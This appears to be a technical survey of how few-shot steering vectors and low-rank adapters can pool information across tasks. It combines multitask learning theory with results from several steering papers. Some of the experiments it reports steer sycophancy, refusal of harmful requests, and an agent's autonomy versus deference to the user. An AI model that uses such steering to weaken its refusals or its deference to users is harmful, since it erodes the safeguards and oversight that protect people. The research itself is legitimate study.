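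Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, assume only that the source tasks and the new task are random draws from one population of tasks. In their bound, the error from learning the shared part falls as the number of tasks grows, but more examples per task don't reduce it. They illustrate this with tasks that each produce the same single example every time, so that more examples add nothing and only new tasks help. They also note that sharing helps little if the data already vary in only about *k* directions.

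*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) assumes more about the tasks so that every source example helps. The source tasks must cover all *k* directions about equally, the new task must lie in their span, and the source inputs must vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs do. But the theorem also requires well over *d* examples for each source task, which is enough to solve that task alone.

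*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) removed that requirement for inputs that follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. An input that points along a direction the tasks use tends to produce a larger answer, positive or negative. The method therefore weights each input by its squared answer and finds the directions in which the weighted inputs from all tasks vary most. It works with a small, fixed number of examples per task, too few to learn any task on its own.

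This method's error doesn't vanish even when the answers contain no noise. Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization*, fix this by alternating between fitting each task's coefficients with the subspace held fixed and refitting the subspace with the coefficients held fixed. Their method needs a reasonable starting guess, and slightly more examples per task as the number of tasks grows.

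The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. There are *T* source tasks with *n* examples each, and the new task has *m* examples. In the first row, the new task also has *n* examples, and the inputs vary equally in all *d* dimensions. The last column uses *k* = 5 and *d* = 4,096.

| Analysis | Error on a new task depends on | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer and colleagues | *k*√(*d/T*) + √(*k/n*) | Far more than 102,400 tasks |
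| Du and colleagues | *kd*/(*nT*) + *k/m* | Far more than 4,096 examples per source task |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | *k*²*d*/(*nT*) + *k/m* | About 102,400 examples in total, with any number per task |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | *k*²*d*/(*nT*) + *k/m* | About 102,400 examples in total, with about 50 per task |

In the last three rows, the new task's own examples are needed only to estimate *k* coefficients, and the source tasks' data must cover everything that depends on *d*. If the source tasks supply too little data, pooling can do harm. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that when the squared error in the subspace is much larger than *d/m*, the new task may do worse than it would alone. This is the same break-even point as before, except that part of the vector is now missing because the subspace is inaccurate.

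The company's 2,000 pairs are at least 50 times too few for every row of the table, but they were enough to find a fairly good subspace for difference-of-means vectors. Specifying five directions in 4,096 dimensions takes about 20,000 numbers. In the regression model, 2,000 examples provide 2,000 numbers, whereas 2,000 difference vectors provide over 8 million. So a developer who can compute an intervention by averaging activations may need far fewer source examples than one who has to train it on answers. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because a written answer provides a training target for every token.

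In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) find the minimum number of examples per task for yes-or-no tasks that each have a perfect linear classifier inside the shared subspace. Without further assumptions about the inputs, the minimum is *k* + 2, where *k* is the dimension of the subspace, so a five-dimensional subspace requires seven examples per task. A linear classifier in *k* dimensions can fit any labels on *k* + 1 typical points, so with that many examples even a wrong subspace fits perfectly. With one more example, the labels will sometimes be impossible to fit in a wrong subspace, and the method picks the subspace where this happens least often.

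The company's ten pairs per task would meet that minimum, but the number of tasks in the bound grows exponentially with *k*. For five directions and an error of 10%, the formula gives more than 100 trillion tasks, ignoring constant factors. Aliakbarpour and colleagues also show that sharing has no benefit when there are *k* tasks or fewer. Any *k* vectors lie in some *k*-dimensional subspace, so assuming that they share one adds no information about them.

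### Tasks that compete for one adapter

So far, the only downside of adding tasks has been noise. When many tasks share a single low-rank adapter, they also share its limited capacity, because the adapter's output for every task can depend only on the *r* numbers *Ah*.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, treats them as a channel with limited capacity. Write *Z* for the *r* numbers and *Y*ₜ for the correct answer on task *t*. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *Y*ₜ) measures, in bits, how much knowing *Z* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*ₜ. Khan proves that

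the sum of *I*(*Z*; *Y*ₜ) over all tasks ≤ *C* + *TC*

where *C* is the most information that *Z* can carry about the input. *TC*, the *total correlation*, is the sum of the uncertainties of the separate answers minus the uncertainty of all the answers together. It is zero if the answers are independent and large if they predict one another.

Suppose 200 yes-or-no tasks each have one bit of uncertainty. If they are independent, *Z* must carry 200 bits to answer them all. If they form 20 groups of ten, with identical answers within each group, *TC* is 200 − 20 = 180 bits, and *Z* needs only 20 bits. If a developer keeps adding unrelated tasks without raising *C*, the average information per task falls toward zero.

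Khan also shows that *C* grows at most in proportion to the rank. An adapter shared by many tasks therefore needs a rank that grows roughly in proportion to the number of distinct tasks, counting near-duplicates as one task. This is only a rough guide, because the proof adds random noise to *Z*, and without noise a single real number could in principle carry unlimited information. If the overall size of *A* is fixed, *C* levels off as the rank rises.

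The alternative is to divide the rank among several adapters, one for each cluster of related tasks. Khan's theorem gives the change in total information:

gain from clusters = (leftover dependence with one adapter − leftover dependence with clusters) − dependence between clusters

The leftover dependence is the total correlation that remains among the answers once *Z* is known. It is high when the adapter hasn't captured what its tasks have in common. The last term is the correlation between tasks in different clusters, which separate adapters can't use. If clustering cuts the leftover dependence from 3 bits to 1, and the correlation between clusters is 0.5 bits, clustering gains 1.5 bits.

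By the theorem, clusters do better if and only if this gain is positive, but the proof assumes that every adapter fills its whole capacity with information about the answers. Otherwise the formula has another term, which could change the sign of the gain. A developer also has to train both versions to measure the leftover dependence, so the theorem is better for explaining a result than for predicting one. To choose clusters in advance, Khan suggests comparing the tasks' gradients, the directions in which each task would push the adapter during training. In a linear model with normally distributed data and equally strong, equally noisy tasks, tasks with more similar gradients also have more strongly correlated answers.

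Khan tested this on BERT, a small language model from 2018, with 12 emotion labels as the tasks. The score was the chance that the model ranks a text with the emotion above a text without it. At a total rank of 8, one shared adapter scored 0.708 and clustered adapters scored 0.821. But random clusters averaged 0.800, so most of the gain came from having several adapters rather than from grouping similar tasks.

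Capacity also seems not to have been the main problem. Raising the shared adapter's rank from 4 to 32 didn't improve its score. In an earlier set of runs, a single shared adapter reached 0.903 at rank 4 when Khan trained it with PCGrad, which removes conflicts between the tasks' gradients at each step. One small adapter evidently had room for all 12 tasks, but ordinary training failed to use it. These tasks don't seem to have come near the proven capacity limit.

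### From linear theory to a language model

The subspace calculation for difference-of-means vectors works even if the language model is nonlinear, because the vectors are just differences between average activations, however the model computed them. The nonlinearity matters only when the company adds a vector to the activations and later layers process the result.

For interventions trained on answers, some kinds of nonlinearity are harmless. Cai and colleagues allow the answer to be any of many nonlinear functions of *β·x*. With normally distributed inputs, they get the same rate for yes-or-no answers as for linear regression, because the average of the input multiplied by the answer still points along *β*. Language model activations needn't be normally distributed, so this argument may fail for them.

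Du and colleagues let the shared part be nonlinear, such as a neural network, and replace *kd* in their bound with a measure of how complex that part can be. They still assume that all tasks have the same kind of inputs, that the task-specific part is linear, and that training finds the best possible fit. The company's behaviors violate at least the first assumption, since prompts about medicine don't look like prompts about slang.

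Less is known about nonlinear task-specific parts. Covering *k* directions takes at least *k* source tasks when both source and new tasks are linear, but *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) notes that there was no clear analysis of how many are needed when either is nonlinear. This matters for steering because five coefficients affect the model's output through many nonlinear layers. The source tasks could use all five directions and still reveal little about how the model responds to a new combination of them.

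If the intervention is small, the output changes almost in proportion to the adapter's parameters, so a linear approximation is reasonable and the regression bounds apply roughly, with the parameter count in place of *d*. A rank-8 adapter on one matrix therefore needs about 16 times as many examples from the source tasks as a vector trained the same way. The new task still has to fit only five coefficients, so with enough source data, pooling would give the company a more expressive intervention from the same ten examples. However, an adapter seems to help most when the change in behavior is large, which is where the linear approximation is least reliable.

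All of these bounds also take *k* as given. If the company's 200 behaviors needed 50 directions instead of five, each direction would be a tenth as strong, and *λ* would fall from 18 to 1.8. The squared error in Cai and colleagues' formula would rise from 0.11 to more than 1, and 2,000 pairs would no longer guarantee a useful subspace even for steering vectors.

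## Measurements on interventions trained one task at a time

How much pooling can help depends on how noisy each task's own estimate is and how much the tasks have in common. Researchers have measured both on interventions they fitted separately for each task. Some of these experiments used plenty of data, so their results show roughly how well a steering vector could work if pooling removed all of its noise.

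### How noisy a vector from ten pairs is

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using two-choice questions about a model's personality and its conduct as an assistant. For each behavior, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 contrastive pairs, then drew smaller random subsets of those pairs, 25 of each size. Braun measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most behaviors, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

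These figures give a rough idea of what to expect from ten pairs. If the reference has squared length *R* and the error in a single pair has squared length *N*, then for a subset of *n* pairs

cosine² ≈ *R* / (*R* + *N*·(1/*n* − 1/500))

The 1/500 appears because the subset comes from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A behavior that only just reaches 0.95 with 150 pairs has an *N* about 23 times its *R*. With ten pairs, its cosine would be about 0.55, an angle of 56 degrees. Most of Braun's behaviors should have a higher cosine than that. In the company's invented case, *N* is about ten times *R*, which gives a cosine of 0.98 with 150 pairs and 0.7 with ten, so the invented noise is in a realistic range.

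To rank the behaviors by how easily they could be steered, Braun also added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the matching answer rose on 500 new questions. Easily steered behaviors needed fewer pairs for their vectors to approach the references, because their individual difference vectors agreed more closely in direction. For the six hardest behaviors to steer, the difference vectors were much more scattered, and some were orthogonal to their own average. Steering also backfired on more questions for behaviors whose difference vectors agreed less.

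This is a problem for pooling because the formula for *w* gives other tasks the most weight where a task's own estimate is noisiest. In Braun's data, the noisiest behaviors tend to be those that a vector steers badly even when it comes from 250 pairs, so pooling would bring the company's ten-pair vector closer to one that hardly works. Braun attributes the poor steering to a single direction being a poor approximation of how the model represents these behaviors. If so, a more accurate vector won't help much, and they need a more expressive intervention.

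The company could check for this by computing the 45 cosines between the difference vectors from its ten pairs. If the average cosine is *ρ* and the vectors have similar lengths, the cosine between the ten-pair vector and the true one is about √(10*ρ* / (1 + 9*ρ*)). That is 0.9 when *ρ* is 0.3, but only 0.4 when *ρ* is 0.02.

A large angle doesn't always mean bad steering, though. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, for example with and without explicit instructions. The resulting vectors for one behavior pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well overall. Those differences came from the prompts rather than a shortage of pairs, so they don't prove that a vector made noisy by having few pairs would work equally well.

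### A vector and an adapter given the same examples

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares steering with LoRA at several sample sizes. Its steering method, SKOP, acts on *attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each token has a query and each earlier token has a key, and the better the two match, the more information flows from the earlier token. Adding a steering vector to the queries changes these matches. Luo and colleagues found that this often draws attention away from the few tokens that matter. For example, a steered model might output that a price is missing from a math problem when the price is given. SKOP removes the parts of the steering vector that cause this shift.

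They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and gave the steering methods and a rank-16 LoRA the same number of examples each time. The vectors made the model more truthful than the LoRA did at every sample size. The LoRA also did more damage to the model's general abilities as the number of examples grew. The table gives results from their main experiment. General ability is the average of four benchmarks for reasoning and instruction following, measured while steering toward truthfulness and three other behaviors.

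| Intervention | Truthfulness score | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 |
| Query steering vector | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 |

The LoRA didn't catch up when given more examples, so overfitting to a few examples was probably not its only problem, and information from other tasks might not have let it catch up either. This is weak evidence against adapters in general, because the comparison at several sample sizes covers one behavior and one LoRA setup, which changed only the query and key weights. Luo and colleagues offer it as a point of reference rather than a full comparison with fine-tuning.

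SKOP uses data from outside the task. Luo and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 ordinary examples, such as math problems and reading passages, to find which directions disturb attention. As few as 250 examples were enough to recover much of the lost ability. Since these directions depend on the model's keys and not on the behavior, the company could compute them once and reuse them for all 200 changes. That would reduce side effects, but it wouldn't make a vector estimated from ten pairs less noisy.

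### Getting more out of the same examples

A developer can also extract more information from each example. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) does this by approximating how one small step of fine-tuning would change the activations. The method computes the gradient of the loss on the examples. For each new prompt, it runs the model twice, once with the original weights and once with weights shifted very slightly along the gradient. It then scales up the difference between the two activations at one layer and adds it to the activation there. The added vector depends on the prompt, so this intervention is more expressive than a fixed steering vector, even though it doesn't train any new parameters.

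Sharma and Trivedi gave each method 50 examples of each of seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, and measured how often the model preferred the answer that showed the behavior. These are the averages over the seven:

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 0.69 | 0.57 |
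| Trained small network | 0.63 | – |
| COLD-Steer | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The small network, which changes the activation in a way that depends on the input, is the most expressive of the trained methods. It did worse than the trained vector and hardly better than no steering. On refusal it lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.36. These results are consistent with overfitting, even though the network had five times as many examples as the company has.

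Sharma and Trivedi claim that COLD-Steer achieves up to 95% steering effectiveness with 50 times fewer examples than the best competing method. Its advantage was smaller when the model had to write its own answers. A judge model rated answers from Llama 2 7B Chat out of 10 for showing the behavior, and the average was 2.9 without steering, 3.0 with the difference-of-means vector and 3.5 with COLD-Steer. In the base version of Llama 2, the difference-of-means vector scored slightly higher than COLD-Steer. Sharma and Trivedi point out that the examples were multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to open-ended writing.

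One COLD-Steer experiment used only ten examples to try to make the model's answers to survey questions match those of a demographic group, such as Republicans or women. Averaged over eight groups, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers (zero for a perfect match) was 2.3 without steering and 1.6 with a trained vector. The main version of COLD-Steer reduced it only to 2.2, while a simpler version, which averages the gradients with respect to the activation into one fixed vector, reduced it to 0.9. But the simpler version had little effect on most of the multiple-choice behaviors, and a developer with ten examples may struggle to tell which version a new task needs.

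COLD-Steer would also need a lot of storage for a company with 200 behaviors. Its main version stores a gradient as large as the model for each behavior, which adds up to 1.4 trillion numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. Still, it uses nothing from other tasks, so it is a useful baseline for methods that pool information across tasks. A pooled intervention that only beats a difference-of-means vector from the same ten pairs may be no better than what the company could get by using COLD-Steer on those pairs alone.

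### Failures that more examples wouldn't fix

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built steering vectors for 36 writing styles in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They generated about 5,000 responses for each style before filtering, so the vectors should contain little noise. Even good pooling is therefore unlikely to fix any failures.

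Some styles worked well in both models, including bullet points, a formal tone and words in capitals for emphasis. Rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the ten weakest in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work better for styles that affect the whole text than for ones that matter only in certain places, such as rhyme at the end of a line. This is plausible because a fixed vector shifts the activations at every token by the same amount.

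Each vector's strength and layer had been tuned on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. When the same vectors were used for emails and summaries, many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person transferred badly in both models, whereas the tweet style became stronger. These changes may come partly from the scoring, because a different judge model graded the summaries and emails. But the company should probably test its vectors on the kind of text it wants to change, though ten pairs leave few examples for that.

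Many users will want several changes at once. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two styles together, the average score for each style fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and on how they combined the vectors. One method removed the overlap between the two vectors before adding them, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the resulting text scored only 37 for coherence, below the study's minimum of 75. This method could remove overlap only for vectors that worked best at the same layer. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text coherent but weakened the styles. With four styles at once, most methods expressed them barely or not at all.

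Difference-of-means vectors can also fall short because averaging finds the wrong vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* shows this for image generators improved by reinforcement learning. For a generator that had learned to draw requested text accurately, adding the average change in activations from reinforcement learning to the original generator recovered only 21.5% of the improvement. Fitting fixed vectors so that the original generator's outputs matched the improved one's recovered 94.4%. Almost all of that gain came from the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the average change.

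The same researchers compared the fitted vectors with a LoRA that had the same number of parameters and was fitted to the same data. On generators improved by reinforcement learning, they detected no advantage for the LoRA, and on one video generator the LoRA recovered 70% of the improvement while the vectors recovered 112%. When fine-tuning had taught the generator to draw six fictional people, the vectors recovered between 68% and 83% of the gain in likeness, and the LoRA recovered more. Because both had the same number of parameters, the LoRA's advantage there must come from letting the change depend on the input.

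### Orthogonal vectors with similar effects

The simplest measurement of shared structure is the cosine between the vectors of different tasks. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) compared steering vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. Yap trained a linear classifier to recognize each trait from the model's activations and turned the classifier's weights into a steering vector. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086. Random vectors in the same 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the five are nearly unrelated in direction.

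However, most of these vectors act at different layers, and a direction may not have the same meaning across layers. Only the tool-use and risk vectors act at the same layer, and their cosine similarity was −0.065.

The effects of the vectors overlapped much more than their directions did. Yap tested the model on 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests to the user. All five vectors, including the deference vector, reduced these requests. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly move the model along a single axis between acting alone and deferring to the user.

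Part of that overlap comes from how Yap measured autonomy. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a model that stopped using tools also passed. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure, but they mostly suppressed questions to the user without producing other actions. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors did make the model act more on its own, but they led to different actions. With the autonomy vector at the strength Yap chose, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector 88% were web searches.

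Vectors can be nearly orthogonal and still have much the same effect. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.25 along some direction *u*, and are otherwise orthogonal. Their cosine is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. If the later layers respond strongly to *u* and hardly at all to the rest, both vectors will steer the model in much the same way. For pooling, similarity in the directions that affect the output matters more than overall similarity, and the cosine can be low even when the vectors are similar in those directions.

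Yap's tool-use and risk classifiers also explained their traits equally well on held-out examples, yet the risk vector never made the model take more actions of its own. A direction that tracks a behavior doesn't necessarily cause it, so a method that predicts steering vectors from task descriptions could predict a vector like this one accurately and still fail to steer the model.

### Adapters trained separately or by one generator

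In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured cosines between adapters that each store the contents of one text passage. They trained some adapters separately, either on the passage's text or on questions about it. Others came from two hypernetworks, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, which read a passage and output an adapter for it. The table's last column gives the share of the adapters' total squared length that lies along their strongest common direction.

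| Adapters | Model | Average cosine | Strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on text | Gemma 2 2B | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Trained on text | Qwen3 8B | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Trained on questions | Gemma 2 2B | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Trained on questions | Qwen3 8B | 0.025 | 2.6% |
| From Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma 2 2B | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| From SHINE | Qwen3 8B | 0.888 | 88.8% |

The passages are the same in every row, so their similarity can't explain the difference. Many different adapters can store the same passage, and separate training runs produce dissimilar ones, but those from a single generator resemble one another. The high cosines between the generator's adapters don't prove that the passages share much knowledge, because some of what the adapters share may be general, such as a tendency to answer from a stored text.

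Random starting values can also make adapters look similar or different. Training an adapter *BA* usually starts with random numbers in *A*. Earlier researchers noticed that adapters for different tasks had very similar *A* matrices, took this as a sign of shared knowledge, and designed methods that use one *A* for all tasks. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (Ban and Ji, 2025) tested that interpretation by training adapters for classification and summarization in Llama 2 7B, with the same or different random starting values.

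The *A* matrices for the two tasks were highly similar when they had the same starting values, but *A* matrices with different starting values had little in common, even when both adapters were for the same task. The similarity came from the starting values, because *A* barely changed during training. The *B* matrices changed much more and stayed moderately similar across both tasks and starting values.

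This affects how to read cosines between whole adapters. For two rank-1 adapters, with rows *a* and *a*′ and columns *b* and *b*′,

cosine between adapters = (cosine of *a* and *a*′) × (cosine of *b* and *b*′)

Random rows in thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal. If *A* stays close to its starting values, two adapters that started from different values will have a cosine near zero even if their *B* matrices are identical. So a low cosine between separately trained adapters may not be evidence that their tasks differ. To check, a developer could train two adapters on the same task from different starting values and use their cosine as the baseline.

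Ban and Ji concluded that tasks should share *B* instead of *A*. In one experiment, eight clients each trained an adapter on a different language task and repeatedly averaged either *A* or *B* across clients. The experiment tested each client on all eight tasks, scoring word overlap with the correct answer. The average score was 66.3 when clients shared *B* and 44.3 when they shared *A*. Testing clients on each other's tasks favors sharing the matrix that holds most of what each client learned, but the company needs each intervention to do well on its own task. Ban and Ji's other method, ALoRA, trains several *A* matrices with one shared *B* on all the tasks together. In Llama 2 7B, it improved the average score by only 0.68 points over a method that shares *A*.

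### What near-orthogonality rules out

If many tasks have true vectors of equal length, and the average cosine between them is *c*, then their mean contains only a fraction *c* of each vector's squared length. Near-orthogonal tasks therefore have no useful common mean to shrink toward. In the company's invented case, a vector from ten pairs is about 45 degrees from the true one. Here is what the mean would add if the true vectors had some of the average cosines that Yang and colleagues found for adapters:

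| Average cosine | Angle from the truth, mean alone | Angle, mean and ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 81° | 45° |
| 0.144 | 68° | 43° |
| 0.888 | 20° | 19° |

Noise makes estimated vectors look less alike, so measured cosines are lower than the true ones. If two behaviors have the same true vector and each estimate is 45 degrees off in its own random direction, the cosine between the estimates will be about 0.5. Correcting for this much noise would double a measured cosine of 0.025 to 0.05, which is still too low for the mean to help.

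Near-orthogonality among many tasks also rules out a small shared subspace. If 200 vectors of equal length are all orthogonal, no five directions can account for more than 5/200, or 2.5%, of their total squared length. Yap's five traits are too few to show whether such a subspace exists, since any five vectors fit in five dimensions. An average cosine near zero doesn't rule one out either, because positive and negative cosines can cancel, as they would for a mix of formal and casual behaviors. Checking for a shared subspace requires the absolute values of the individual cosines or the share of total squared length that the strongest directions account for.

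A synthetic estimate could still work even if all 200 vectors were orthogonal, so that neither their mean nor a small subspace helped with a new behavior. Suppose the right steering vector for every behavior were half the activation that the model produces when it reads the behavior's description. A developer who knew this rule could compute a new behavior's vector from its description, without any examples, and *T* in the Fay–Herriot model would be zero.

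The rule is hard to learn from the tasks available. An arbitrary linear map from descriptions to vectors has almost 17 million entries at width 4,096, and 200 tasks give its output for only 200 descriptions. A description unlike any of them would depend on a part of the map that the company has no data on. The company would need many more tasks, or a rule much simpler than an arbitrary map. Cosines between the vectors can't show whether such a rule exists, so the company would have to set some behaviors aside, predict their vectors from their descriptions and test whether the predicted vectors steer the model.

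## Experiments on steering: shared directions and generated vectors

Researchers have tried sharing a few fixed directions across steering tasks, so that a new task's examples only have to determine how much of each direction to add. They have also tried sharing a network that produces the whole vector for a new task from its written description.

### Five directions and twelve examples

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, fixed the directions before looking at any task. They chose the Big Five personality traits, which include conscientiousness and openness, for reasoning tasks, and fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness for safety tasks. To get a vector for conscientiousness, they instructed the model to act organized and disciplined, then careless and lazy, and took the difference between the activations. Each vector took less than five minutes to compute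 and needed no task examples.

A new task then has only five unknowns, the coefficients in

steered activation = *h* + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + α₅*v*₅

To find them, Han and colleagues picked twelve examples, balanced between questions the unsteered model answers correctly and questions it gets wrong. They tried 400 sets of coefficients. They spread the first 50 evenly over the allowed range, from −2 to 2. They chose each of the other 350 by using a statistical model of the scores so far to find the set with the largest expected improvement. This procedure, *Bayesian optimization*, suits problems with few unknowns where each trial is slow.

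With 400 tries and twelve examples, some combination will probably do well by luck. Han and colleagues therefore penalized any damage to correct answers. For each question the model originally got wrong, the score rises by the increase in the correct answer's log-probability, typically 1 to 3. For each question it originally got right, the score falls by 20 if the steered model gets it wrong and by 10 if it stays right but becomes less confident. The typical gain from fixing one error is therefore too small to offset breaking a correct answer.

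Steer2Adapt was tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and nine tasks, such as predicting the output of code, counting letters and refusing harmful requests. It improved scores by 8.2% on average. The next table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over all 27 combinations of task and model. The two single-vector methods used the same twelve examples.

| Method | Average change | Better than no steering |
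|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | −0.8 | 11 of 27 |
| Written instruction | +0.6 | 15 of 27 |
| Best single concept vector | +1.8 | 16 of 27 |
| Steer2Adapt | +4.6 | 27 of 27 |

The difference-of-means vector beat Steer2Adapt by 0.5 to 3.7 points on sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 and on sycophancy, bias and letter counting in Mistral. It's a weak baseline, though, since COLD-Steer had also beaten such vectors on most behaviors without using other tasks. More than a quarter of the 8.2% comes from refusal in Mistral, where the score rose from 49.7 to 79.2. A single concept vector reached 74.9 there.

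Steer2Adapt shows that a few coefficients can be enough when the directions are good. But people chose those directions, so the results are little evidence of whether a developer could estimate them from other tasks. In one small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Han and colleagues replaced the five hand-picked safety concepts with vectors derived from related safety tasks. The average over the four safety tasks was 73.2 without steering, 75.6 with the task-derived vectors and 79.1 with the hand-picked concepts. The task-derived vectors therefore gave about 40% of the gain that the hand-picked concepts did.

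Steering with the wrong directions can make a model perform worse. When Han and colleagues used the safety concepts for reasoning tasks, the code task kept about half of its gain, but social reasoning and arithmetic fell below their unsteered scores. Adding a few irrelevant directions to the right ones made little difference on four of the five reasoning tasks. On the fifth, logic, it removed nearly all of the gain in one test and left the model worse than without steering in another. In the earlier subspace formula, each added direction also adds noise, and with twelve examples, little extra noise is tolerable.

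The coefficients would be hard to set by intuition. The best combination for code had more conscientiousness and less openness, which makes sense, but the best combination for reducing bias relied mostly on honesty and subtracted some fairness. The coefficients for the same task also varied a lot between models.

### AxBench and its baselines

To test whether a network can predict steering vectors, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, used AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues had introduced the same year. Its standard test has 500 concepts, each with a short description such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". The descriptions are labels for features that a sparse autoencoder found in Google's Gemma 2 models. (A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into recurring directions.)

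The steered model has to answer an ordinary question while expressing an unrelated concept. For example, it might have to explain how to organize clothes drawers using scientific terms about research findings. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (*C*), following the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The answer's score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

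If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall.

AxBench fits most of its baselines separately for each concept, using 72 examples that express the concept and 72 that don't. These baselines include LoRAs, difference-of-means vectors, and ReFT-r1 vectors, which are trained by gradient descent. The prompting baseline needs no examples. GPT-4o-mini turns the concept's description into an instruction, which goes in front of the user's question.

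### HyperSteer: predicting a vector from a description

HyperSteer is a hypernetwork that reads a concept's description, which Sun and colleagues call a steering prompt, and outputs a steering vector. It starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with some later layers removed. A small network at the end turns the activation at the description's last token into the steering vector. The steered model adds this vector at every token in layer 20.

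Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on about 16,000 steering prompts, each paired with 72 ordinary questions (base prompts), for a total of about 1.15 million examples. They used the usual language-modeling loss, which falls as the steered model assigns a higher probability to a target answer that expresses the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers. Training changed only the hypernetwork.

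The simplest of the several versions compared takes only the description as input, so it gives a concept the same vector whatever the user asks. The best version also takes the steered model's activations on the user's question, so it can produce a different vector for each question. The table shows average AxBench scores, out of 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, concepts in training | Gemma 2 2B, new concepts | Gemma 2 9B, concepts in training | Gemma 2 9B, new concepts |
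|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| LoRA, one per concept | 0.641 | – | 0.602 | – |
| Trained vector, one per concept | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and question | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

On new concepts, the best version beats vectors trained separately on each concept's own examples. But it has the advantages of using other tasks and being more expressive than a fixed vector.

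The description-only version isolates the effect of pooling, because it also produces one fixed vector per concept. In the 9B model, its vectors for new concepts did as well as the separately trained ones (0.633 against 0.630), although it had seen no examples of those concepts. In the 2B model, they scored about three quarters as high (0.373 against 0.509). The two groups of 500 concepts differ, but prompting scores about the same on both, so neither is much harder than the other.

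The comparison is even closer on the training concepts, because both methods learned from examples of them. Pooling made almost no difference in the 2B model (0.512 against 0.509) and raised the score by 0.12 in the 9B model. Letting the vector depend on the question added 0.23 in the 2B model and 0.34 in the 9B model, so most of HyperSteer's advantage seems to come from being more expressive.

The more expressive version may still be possible only with pooling. When Sharma and Trivedi trained a small input-dependent network on 50 examples of a single behavior, it did hardly better than no steering. Sun and colleagues didn't train their best version on one concept at a time, so their results don't show how much it depends on the other concepts.

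A better single-task method might also have closed the gap. Gröger and colleagues later trained separate interventions for each of the same 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. On AxBench's steering score, constant vectors reached 0.867 and rank-8 LoRAs 0.914, compared with 0.742 for HyperSteer. They used the other tasks only to choose the learning rate, taking the one that worked best on the other 499 concepts. A hypernetwork requires far more sharing, and a company could choose learning rates this way for any intervention it already fits separately.

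### Later methods that share more

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced FLAS, which moves the activation in several small steps instead of adding one vector. At each step, a small network reads the current activation *h*, the concept's description *c* and the time *t*, and outputs a direction *v*:

new *h* = *h* + (*T*/3) · *v*(*h*, *t*, *c*)

The model repeats this three times, and *T* sets the overall strength. The direction can change between steps and between tokens. All concepts share the same network and strength, and only the description is specific to a new concept.

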